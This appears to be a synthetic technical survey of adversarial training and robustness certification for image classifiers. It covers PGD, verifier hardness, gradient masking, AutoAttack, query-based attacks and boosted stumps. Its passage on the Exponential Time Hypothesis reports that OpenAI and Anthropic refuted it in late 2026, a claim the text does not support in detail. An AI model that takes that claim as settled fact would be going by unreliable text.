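# Adversarial training with formal guarantees, and why training on heuristic attacks remains the norm

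## Adversarial training and the kinds of guarantee it can have

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model to respond correctly even when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The alterations are usually small. For example, a change to a photograph that is too slight for the eye to detect can make an image classifier mislabel it, even though the classifier labelled the original correctly. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples while the model is learning and trains the model to answer them correctly.

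What we can conclude from the result of adversarial training depends on how the procedure picks the altered inputs. The usual procedure searches for harmful inputs with a heuristic, which can miss some. Other procedures come with a theorem, but the theorems guarantee quite different things, and it is easy to credit a method with more than its theorem states.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject, which began as a question about security, to two independent findings. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time, and they framed finding the evading input as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named such inputs adversarial examples. These inputs take little computation to find, but random noise rarely produces one unless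 the noise is large, so testing a model on noisy data reveals little about its worst case.

Any worst-case claim must specify what the adversary may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper that gave adversarial training its standard form, defines a set of permitted changes, the perturbation set, for each data point x. Most work allows all inputs within a distance epsilon of x, measured in some norm. In the l-infinity norm, the most common choice for images, each coordinate may change by at most epsilon. With epsilon at 2/255, every pixel may change independently by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. The l2 norm instead limits the straight-line length of the change. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by much more than 2/255, so a proof about the l-infinity set does not cover rotation.

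### The min-max objective and its two bounds

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average. Write f for the model, θ for its weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and C(x) for the perturbation set around x:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in C(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

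The inner maximum is the worst-case loss at x, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep that loss low. For a deep network, nobody has a practical way to compute the inner maximum exactly at the scale of a training run. Training methods replace it with an approximation that takes less compute, which can underestimate or overestimate the true maximum.

One option is to run an attack. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the loss without leaving C(x). The point where it stops, x_adv, is in C(x), so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over that set.

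The other option is to bound the model's outputs over the whole of C(x). A classifier gives each class a score, and the margin over class i is the correct class's score minus the score of class i. The prediction stays correct exactly as long as every margin stays positive. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out how bounds on the margins become a bound on the loss. Suppose some procedure yields, for each rival class, a number that the margin never falls below anywhere in C(x). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the differences between scores, and it rises whenever a margin shrinks. Feed it margins at least as small as any the adversary can reach, and it returns a loss at least as large as any the adversary can cause. Together the two options give an ordering on which everything else in the subject rests:

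loss at x_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from sound bounds

The right-hand side can be loose for two reasons. First, the bound on each margin may be well below the margin's true minimum. Second, the calculation treats each incorrect class separately. The change that makes a cat look most like a dog may not be the one that makes it look most like a truck, but the loss is computed as if a single change had both effects in full.

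Minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss limits that loss, whereas a lower bound, such as the loss at attacked inputs, can fall while the worst case stays the same. If some permitted change makes the model misclassify x, then the model gives the correct class a probability of at most one half at the changed input, so the cross-entropy there is at least ln 2, about 0.693. If the upper bound averages 0.2 over the training set, at most 0.2/0.693 of the training inputs, about 29%, can be vulnerable, because losses are never negative. If instead the loss at attacked inputs averages 0.2, any share of the training inputs could be vulnerable, because the attack may have missed the changes that cause misclassification.

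### Three measures of accuracy

The same ordering carries over to the scores that researchers report, only reversed, since a lower loss goes with a higher accuracy. Take a fixed test set and a fixed perturbation set. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which someone has a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction. True robust accuracy is the share that the model really does classify correctly under every permitted change, proof or no proof. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks. Every input with a proof is truly robust, and every truly robust input survives every attack. Hence:

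certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

where clean accuracy is the score on unaltered inputs. Imagine a model that gets 90 of 100 test images right. Attacks break 30 of the 90, and a proof procedure succeeds on 40 of the remaining 60. The true figure lies somewhere between 40% and 60%, and the 20 undecided images are the whole of the uncertainty. A stronger attack can only lower the 60, and a better prover can only raise the 40.

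Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound, so it is misleading to compare one method's certified accuracy with another's empirical robust accuracy as if they measured the same thing. Brau and colleagues make the related point that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier always permits a proof, even if its margins are so thin that the proof covers only tiny changes to the input.

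### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. With weights w = (2, −1), input x = (1, 0.5) and correct label +1, the total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Because the label is +1, this is also the margin.

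Let the adversary move each coordinate by up to 0.2. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.2 takes 0.4 off the total. Raising the second by 0.2 takes off another 0.2. The coordinates contribute separately, so no permitted change does more damage than these two together. The margin falls to 1.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.9, and it reaches that value at the point (0.8, 0.7). The 3 is the sum of the absolute weights, |2| + |−1|, which mathematicians write ‖w‖₁. For any linear classifier of this form:

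worst-case margin = y(w · x) − ε‖w‖₁

The example illustrates all three terms of the ordering. For two classes, cross-entropy at margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so the unaltered input has a loss of 0.201. A weak attack that moves only the first coordinate reaches (0.8, 0.5), where the margin is 1.1 and the loss is 0.287. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a crude but sound bound. The total can change by at most the length of w times the length of the change, which is √5 × 0.2√2, or about 0.632, so the margin is at least 0.868 and the loss is at most 0.351. The true worst-case loss is 0.341, which lies between the attack's loss and this bound.

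Under the formula, the worst-case margin reaches zero at epsilon = 1.5/3 = 0.5, so no attack with a smaller budget can change the prediction. Putting the formula's worst-case margin into the loss also removes the maximum from the training problem and leaves an ordinary minimisation over w. Adversarial training is therefore exact for linear models and takes almost no extra computation.

### Why deep networks have no such formula

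The linear formula works because a coordinate has the same effect on the total whatever the input is. In a deep network, that effect can depend on the input. Most deep networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), passing positive values through and turning negative ones into zero. A ReLU is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise, and a change in the input can switch it from one state to the other.

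Two of them are enough to cause trouble. Suppose the quantity the adversary wants to raise is

g(x) = max(0, 0.5 − x) + 3 max(0, x − 0.5)

for a single input x = 0.4 that may move by 0.3 either way. At 0.4 the function equals 0.1 and slopes downward, at a rate of −1. The linear recipe would therefore move left as far as possible, to 0.1, where g is 0.4. But the maximum is on the other side. At 0.7 the second ReLU has switched on with its steeper slope, and g is 0.6. An attack that follows the gradient from x makes the same mistake as the formula.

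Going through the cases one at a time works. The function is one straight line below 0.5 and another above it, so the answer is the larger of the maximum values on the two sides. Sälzer and Lange (2021) generalize this in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Once it is fixed which ReLUs are active, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size). The whole problem is therefore tractable when the number of ReLUs is bounded. It is hard in general because n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive states.

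### Verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a budget, and tries to prove that no change to the input within that budget alters the prediction. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the model is robust at that input.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early complete verifier that extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs. The verifier lets variables temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violations step by step, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when repair does not suffice. The team ran it on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex proved several properties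 of these networks, even though naive splitting could have produced 2^300 cases, around 10^90. One such property is that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a quick bound for the whole perturbation set, stop if it proves the property being checked, and otherwise split the problem and bound each part. An incomplete verifier in effect stops after the first bound. It replaces the network with a simpler approximation that covers every output the network can produce and perhaps some it can't. The version that needs the least computation passes an interval for each neuron from layer to layer.

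Verification has improved, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes difficult cases as often infeasible on a reasonable computing budget. Networks trained on attacks are even harder to verify. According to De Palma, these networks resist attacks well, but verifiers fail to certify them in reasonable time.

### What NP-completeness does and does not establish

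Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which is a theoretical reason to expect difficulty. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a short piece of evidence lets a computer check a "yes" quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. The argument turns any instance of 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other".

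The translation turns each variable into an input between 0 and 1. The expression 1 − x represents "not". For "or", the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The last node adds up the clauses. Its value equals the number of clauses only when every clause holds, so an input that produces that value is a satisfying assignment.

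Sälzer and Lange found that the component Katz and colleagues had added to restrict inputs to 0 or 1 excluded nothing. They replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP by using the list of active ReLUs as the evidence, instead of an input that might have an unlimited number of digits. They showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds that it remains NP-hard when ReLUs are the only activations.

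Strictly, the NP-complete task is finding a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary task, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes as coNP-complete. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even estimating a ReLU network's maximum to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, every fast bound is badly loose on some networks.

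None of this proves that complete verification needs exponential time. Known complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, but the claim that every complete verifier must do so depends on a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing a complete verifier as one that must use a worst-case exponential branch and bound.

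That hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in late October 2026, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that week on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic produced another refutation. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 raised to a multiple of n log log n / √(log n). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. The running time is still far from polynomial, so whether P equals NP remains open.

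The consequences for verification are modest. Froese and colleagues had argued that, under the hypothesis, enumerating all the regions on which a network is linear is essentially optimal. That claim has lost its support, but their NP-hardness results never depended on the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. The network in the 3-SAT translation needs only a few nodes per variable and clause, so under that conjecture the worst case for complete verification would still be very nearly exponential. The new algorithms do not help in practice either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates, in a simplified model of the running time, that algorithms of this type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT below about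 2^6000 variables.

A different limit on these results matters more for training. They concern the worst network that anyone could construct, but people who train a network have some control over how it turns out. The theory does not rule out networks that are both useful and easy to verify, and certified training is an attempt to produce them.

### Four things a theorem may cover

A theorem may guarantee that the attack finds the true maximum. The loss at x_adv then equals the worst-case loss, so training minimises the real objective. This holds for linear classifiers. It would be a very strong guarantee for deep ReLU networks, because computing the exact worst-case loss in a two-class problem also determines whether the prediction is robust, so any method that could do it would give a complete verifier.

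Much more often, the theorem is that the training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This holds for any network weights, so the bound can be valid but too high to be useful, as a bound of 5 at every training input would be. Even a low bound applies only to the inputs for which it was computed, and each input outside the training set needs its own calculation.

Neither statement guarantees that training will succeed. That requires a theorem about the training process, showing that the training steps lead from specified starting weights, on a specified kind of data, to a model with a low worst-case loss. If the steps lower only the loss at attacked inputs, a proof that they converge applies only to that attack. Proving robustness then requires a further argument that the attack misses nothing important.

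Finally, a theorem may provide certificates for the finished model. A certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that no permitted change alters the prediction. Certificates can cover inputs outside the training set, and they do not require special training, since a verifier can sometimes certify an ordinary network. Some model designs make certificates easy to compute. If the Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two inputs) is known and small, a single evaluation of the model is enough. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, yields certificates that hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

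A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Suppose the correct label in the linear example were −1 instead of +1. The total would still be at least 0.9 at every permitted input, so the classifier would still answer +1 and the certificate would remain valid, but the classifier would be wrong everywhere in the set. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, which is possible only because a test set has labels. A model in use has no such labels, and Brau and colleagues judge that no existing approach comes close to certifying correctness in that setting.

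## Training on attacks: projected gradient descent

Training a deep network on attacks gives no formal guarantee about its worst-case performance, so the argument for the method is empirical. Researchers have attacked networks trained this way since 2017, and the method has held up far better than most rival defences.

### The training loop

In the procedure of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each attack starts at a random point in the perturbation set. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves every coordinate by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. For the l-infinity set, one step is:

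xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)) ]

The sign function keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. The projection Π moves any coordinate that is more than epsilon from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. After a fixed number of steps, the training algorithm takes a gradient step on the weights, treating the last point reached as an ordinary training example. It then draws new data and attacks the updated network.

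The attack starts from a random point because a network trained only on attacks from the same starting point can learn a loss surface that is shallow at that point and steep nearby, as the online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with epsilon at 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each, so a training iteration needs eight of each where ordinary training needs one. Counting passes slightly overstates the added computation, because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with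 the now common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

Whether the attack finds the maximum of g, the two-ReLU function from the previous section, depends on its random start, because g dips at 0.5 and has its maximum at 0.7. With steps of 0.1, an attack that starts at 0.55 moves to 0.65 and then to 0.75, which the projection pulls back to 0.7. An attack that starts at 0.3 moves left to 0.1 and stops there. A third of the permitted interval, which runs from 0.1 to 0.7, lies above 0.5, so one random start finds the maximum a third of the time. Ten independent starts all miss it with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

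### Danskin's theorem

Once the weights change, a different input may be the worst one, and the update ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows when that does no harm. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss at one training input. Suppose that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in the weights with a gradient that varies continuously, and that exactly one point x* attains the maximum. Then

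∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(f(x*), y)

where the right-hand side treats x* as fixed. The worst point does move as the weights move, but to first order its movement has no effect on the maximum. If the gradient is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers the true worst-case loss.

The gradient at a maximising point is guaranteed to give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss only if no other point attains the maximum. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* omits this condition in a corollary, which is therefore false when several points tie. For example, let two permitted changes have losses 1 + a + b and 1 − 2a + b, where the weights a and b are both currently zero. Both losses are 1. The gradient of the first is (1, 1), so a step of 0.1 against it sets both weights to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.8, but the second, and with it the worst-case loss, rises to 1.1.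 Lowering b alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

Latorre and colleagues identified this flaw in 2023, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). To fix it, they collect several adversarial examples for the same input and look for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example, two thirds of the first gradient plus one third of the second is (0, 1), so the update lowers only b.

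A more serious problem arises when the attack fails to find the maximum. The 2017 paper responds by considering a smaller region in which the point found is the worst. Danskin's theorem then applies only to an adversary confined to that region. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) calls adversarial training a heuristic and notes that the theorem does not strictly apply. ReLUs also violate the theorem's smoothness condition, but only at isolated switching points that training is unlikely to hit exactly.

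### What the random restarts show

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested empirically whether PGD comes close to the maximum. For each of five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss levelled off. The final losses for any one image fell in a narrow band with no outliers, although the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the set of allowed perturbations. The paper conjectures that an attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much better maxima than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

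This is good evidence that PGD does not depend much on a lucky start, but weak evidence about the true maximum, and the paper acknowledges that there may be isolated maxima with much larger values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and random sampling covers very little of a space with that many dimensions. Suppose PGD reaches the worst case only from starting points inside a box that spans 99% of the permitted range in every coordinate. The box fills only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the perturbation set, so the chance that any of 100,000 random starts lands in it is about four in a billion.

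The narrow band of losses means that many distant points have nearly equal losses, which is close to the ties that undermine the corollary to Danskin's theorem. Small differences in loss can also decide whether the network makes a mistake. On MNIST, the paper's own network scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack with one start, 90.4% against the same attack with 20 starts, and 89.3% against an attack with 100 steps and 20 starts.

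### Why one step is not enough

The attack takes up most of the computation, so shortening it makes training faster. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size epsilon from the original input. In the 2017 experiments, a wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM correctly classified 95.1% of test images attacked with FGSM and 0.0% of those attacked with seven steps of PGD. The same architecture trained on PGD scored 56.1% and 50.0% on the same two tests.

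The FGSM-trained network scored 90.3% on unaltered images and even higher on attacked ones, a sign that training had failed. The paper explains that a one-step attack produces a very restricted set of inputs, which the network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to anything else. The training loss still falls because the attack has become a poor estimate of the worst case.

### Masked gradients and broken defences

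A network can defeat a gradient-based attack without being robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before classification. The gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, but inputs that fool the classifier still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine claimed robustness against an adversary with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking caused by their design. Some used operations with no useful gradient, some randomised the input or the network, and some ran computations so deep that gradients vanished or exploded.

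The team built a countermeasure for each problem. For rounding and similar operations, the attack runs the real defence on the forward pass but treats the operation on the backward pass as if it left the input unchanged. For randomised defences, it averages the gradient over many random draws. For very deep computations, it rewrites the problem in other variables. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy. The team excluded two defences with provable claims from the study.

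Researchers responded by testing new defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but these evaluations still often overstated robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had undergone some adaptive evaluation. Using existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, or maximised a loss that was a poor guide to whether the attack would succeed. Several of the thirteen defences combined a new idea with adversarial training, and many of these were less robust than adversarial training alone.

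*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds an earlier case, in which Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten adversarial-example detectors they tested. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge that many evaluations still lack rigour and that robustness to changes that are small in norm remains largely unsolved.

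Networks trained on PGD were the main exception. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that the method masks gradients, and their attacks reduced its CIFAR-10 network to 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% originally reported. The other defence that did not rely on masking, a variant of adversarial training, scored 15% against perturbations about half as large. So training on attacks does not protect a network by itself, and the strength of the attack matters a great deal.

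### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Results from different papers are hard to compare when each team tunes its own attack. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) addressed this by introducing AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients and can succeed where gradient masking stops the other three. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

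The public leaderboard for RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts which designs may enter because a fixed set of attacks can still fail on an unusual defence. In its late-2020 ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained by the 2017 PGD procedure scored 44.04%, less than two points below the original claim. Several newer defences scored close to zero, including one from ICLR 2020 with a clean accuracy of 93.79% and a robust accuracy of 0.26%.

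Training methods that need less computation fared better in the same ranking. Wong, Rice and Kolter had shown that training with a single attack step can work if the step starts from a random point, and their network scored 43.21%. But single-step methods can fail abruptly when the allowed perturbation grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack for networks of one architecture. FreeAT saves computation by using each gradient pass to update both the attack and the weights, and N-FGSM adds random noise before a single step.

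| Training method and data | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAT, CIFAR-10 | 40.23% | 28.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ten-step PGD, CIFAR-10 | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |
| N-FGSM, CIFAR-100 | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| Ten-step PGD, CIFAR-100 | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. N-FGSM stays within about a point of PGD at the three smaller budgets, so testing only at those budgets would not reveal its collapse at 32/255. The paper's own method, which adds a correction to single-step training, avoids the collapse and keeps 3.46% accuracy at that budget.

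### Where the scores stand in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 is a MeanSparse model built on a very large image network, WideResNet-94-16. Its accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, which has the same architecture and a reported accuracy of 74% in 2024. Either way, the record has risen by about 30 points since the 2017 procedure. The newest CIFAR-10 entry in the survey dates from 2024, which may reflect fewer submissions as much as slower progress.

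Much of the gain came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Training this network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large amount for sorting tiny pictures into ten classes. A slightly shallower network in the same study has 316 million weights.

They also fitted curves to many training runs to predict what further scaling would achieve. The curves level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. If that estimate is right, part of the remaining gap is a fault in the benchmark, and a network that answered like a person would still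 be marked wrong on those images.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, the usual budget is half as large, at 4/255. The 30 models in Bunzel's survey average 46.69% robust and 73.12% clean accuracy. That average includes models from as early as 2019, so it understates what the best ones achieve. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% robust accuracy for its largest network, after replacing a one-step training attack with a two-step one.

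Robust models are less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same architecture, where published scores existed, and found that the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

### Automating the evaluation

AI systems can now write, run and revise attack code on their own, so the 2020 conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is a poor guide to what is possible today. They were judging the tools of the time, and no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences they studied.

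Checking a defence for gradient masking is easier to automate than designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one; an attack without access to the network's gradients beats one with it; random search finds adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks miss; allowing larger perturbations does not help the attacker; and even unlimited perturbations fail to break the network. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still rely on masking.

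*Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated testing system that flagged masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%. The system also computes a robustness score about 30 times faster than full testing, and this score ranked ten models in much the same order as AutoAttack did, so it could save evaluators a great deal of work. But the test covered only known cases, so it doesn't show how the system would handle a new kind of masking, and even a very good automated test gives only an upper estimate of robustness.

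### An attack with a theorem

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) prove in *Contract And Conquer* that, under certain conditions, their attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. The attacker can only submit inputs to the target network and read its outputs, without access to its weights or gradients.

The attacker first trains a small substitute network to copy the target's outputs on images near the chosen input x, which the target labels y. A gradient-based attack then finds a permitted change that makes the substitute output a label other than y. If the change also makes the target misclassify the image, the search ends. Otherwise, the attacker adds the failed point and the target's output for it to the substitute's training data, retrains the substitute, and searches again in a smaller region around the failed point. Each new radius is a fixed fraction t of the distance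 between the last two points.

The proof relies on shrinking that region until the substitute's answer cannot change within it. At each failed point, the substitute must reproduce the target's answer, with half the gap between its top two scores exceeding a number m. Its scores can change by at most γ times the distance between two inputs, so its answer stays the same within a distance of m/γ of the failed point. If the target labelled that point y, the substitute would answer y throughout a region this small, and no attack on it could succeed there. But the theorem assumes that the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round, so the earlier point must already have fooled the target. If the first search radius is δ, this happens by the round in which tⁿ⁻¹δ falls to m/γ.

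The theorem depends mostly on that assumption. If the target is robust at x, no adversarial example exists, and the attack on the substitute must eventually fail. But that attack could also fail for other reasons, so its failure doesn't certify that the target is robust at x.

The experiments also fit the theorem only loosely. The method fooled ordinary ImageNet classifiers on all 100 images in each setting within a limit of 500 queries. It uses the first 300 queries to train the substitute. With t at 0.99, the remaining 200 can shrink the radius from 0.125 to no less than about 0.017, so the theorem applies within the query limit only if m/γ is at least that large. In three of the four ImageNet settings, the successful changes have an average size between 0.144 and 0.165, which exceeds the radius of 0.125 that the theorem's setup allows.

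Even a perfect version of this attack would not make PGD training a provable method. Danskin's theorem requires the input with the highest loss, but the attack would guarantee only some input that the network misclassifies. One such input proves that the network is not robust at x, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Proving that no such input exists requires showing that the network classifies every point in the perturbation set correctly, which no number of failed attacks can do.

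## Exact worst cases: decision stumps and Wasserstein penalties

A program can also find the exact worst case for some models other than linear classifiers. One approach uses a model built from decision stumps, which are very simple rules. Another keeps the deep network but replaces the fixed limit on the adversary's changes with a penalty on their size. If the penalty is high enough, gradient ascent finds the true maximum of the penalized loss.

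### Boosted stumps and trees

A decision stump compares one input coordinate with a threshold and outputs one number below the threshold and another at or above it. Boosting adds up many stumps, choosing each new one to reduce the loss of the sum so far. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) showed how to compute the exact worst case of such a sum under an l-infinity budget. Each stump depends on a single coordinate, and the budget lets every coordinate move independently, so the worst-case margin is a sum of separate minima, one per coordinate. The stumps that use a given coordinate add up to a step function, and a program can find its minimum by checking every step within the budget.

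Suppose a coordinate has the value 0.5 and may move by 0.2 in either direction. One stump contributes −0.5 to the margin below 0.4 and +0.5 from 0.4 upwards. Another contributes +0.4 below 0.6 and −0.4 from 0.6 upwards. As the coordinate goes from 0.3 to 0.7, their total is −0.1, then 0.9, then 0.1, so the exact minimum is −0.1. For a model with T stumps, sorting the thresholds takes most of the running time, which grows like T log T.

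The training step is exact too. For a fixed threshold, the worst-case loss is convex in the new stump's two output values, so a standard search finds the best pair. The algorithm repeats this search for each coordinate and each threshold worth considering. Each new stump is therefore the best addition to the current sum, although choosing stumps one at a time may not produce the best sum overall.

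With deeper trees, the coordinates can no longer be treated separately. A tree with two levels can test two coordinates, so the effect of changing one can depend on the value of the other, and finding the exact worst case for a sum of trees is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein minimise each tree's contribution separately and add the results. This gives a sound lower bound on the margin, but the bound can be loose because different trees may reach their minima at different inputs. In the stump example, this method gives −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9, a total that no value of the coordinate produces.

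On eight two-class datasets, the bound for trees trained on it was at most half a percentage point above their exact worst-case error, which takes a much slower solver to compute. On every dataset, these trees also had a lower worst-case error than trees trained on attacks. For telling handwritten 2s from 6s with epsilon at 0.3, their worst-case error was 3.8%, compared with 15.1% for the trees trained on attacks. Almost all the thresholds in the provably trained trees were between 0.3 and 0.7. Most pixels in these images are exactly 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 cannot move them across such a threshold.

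The comparison with adversarial training is somewhat unfair, because the training attack was a random search with only ten iterations. A stronger attack might have narrowed the gap. Trees are poorly suited to photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reached a certified accuracy of 25.3%, against 32.0% for the best certified convolutional network in the comparison. Andriushchenko and Hein took this small difference as evidence that certified training had constrained the networks so heavily that they performed little better than rules about individual pixels.

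### An adversary that pays for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, keep the deep network and consider an adversary that shifts the whole distribution of the data. They measure the size of the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of rearranging one distribution into another:

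W(P, Q) = min over pairings of P with Q of the average of c(z, x)

A pairing moves the probability that Q places at each point x to one or more destinations z, so that the resulting distribution is P. The cost c(z, x) is usually the squared straight-line distance ‖z − x‖². Changing a label has infinite cost, so the adversary changes only inputs. If half the inputs move by 0.2 and the rest stay put, the average cost of this pairing is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, though another pairing might produce P at a lower average cost.

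A limit on the Wasserstein distance restricts only the average change across inputs. Bai, He and colleagues explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that an adversary can therefore change an image near the decision boundary very slightly and make larger changes to images farther away. This makes it strictly stronger than an adversary with the same limit on each input.

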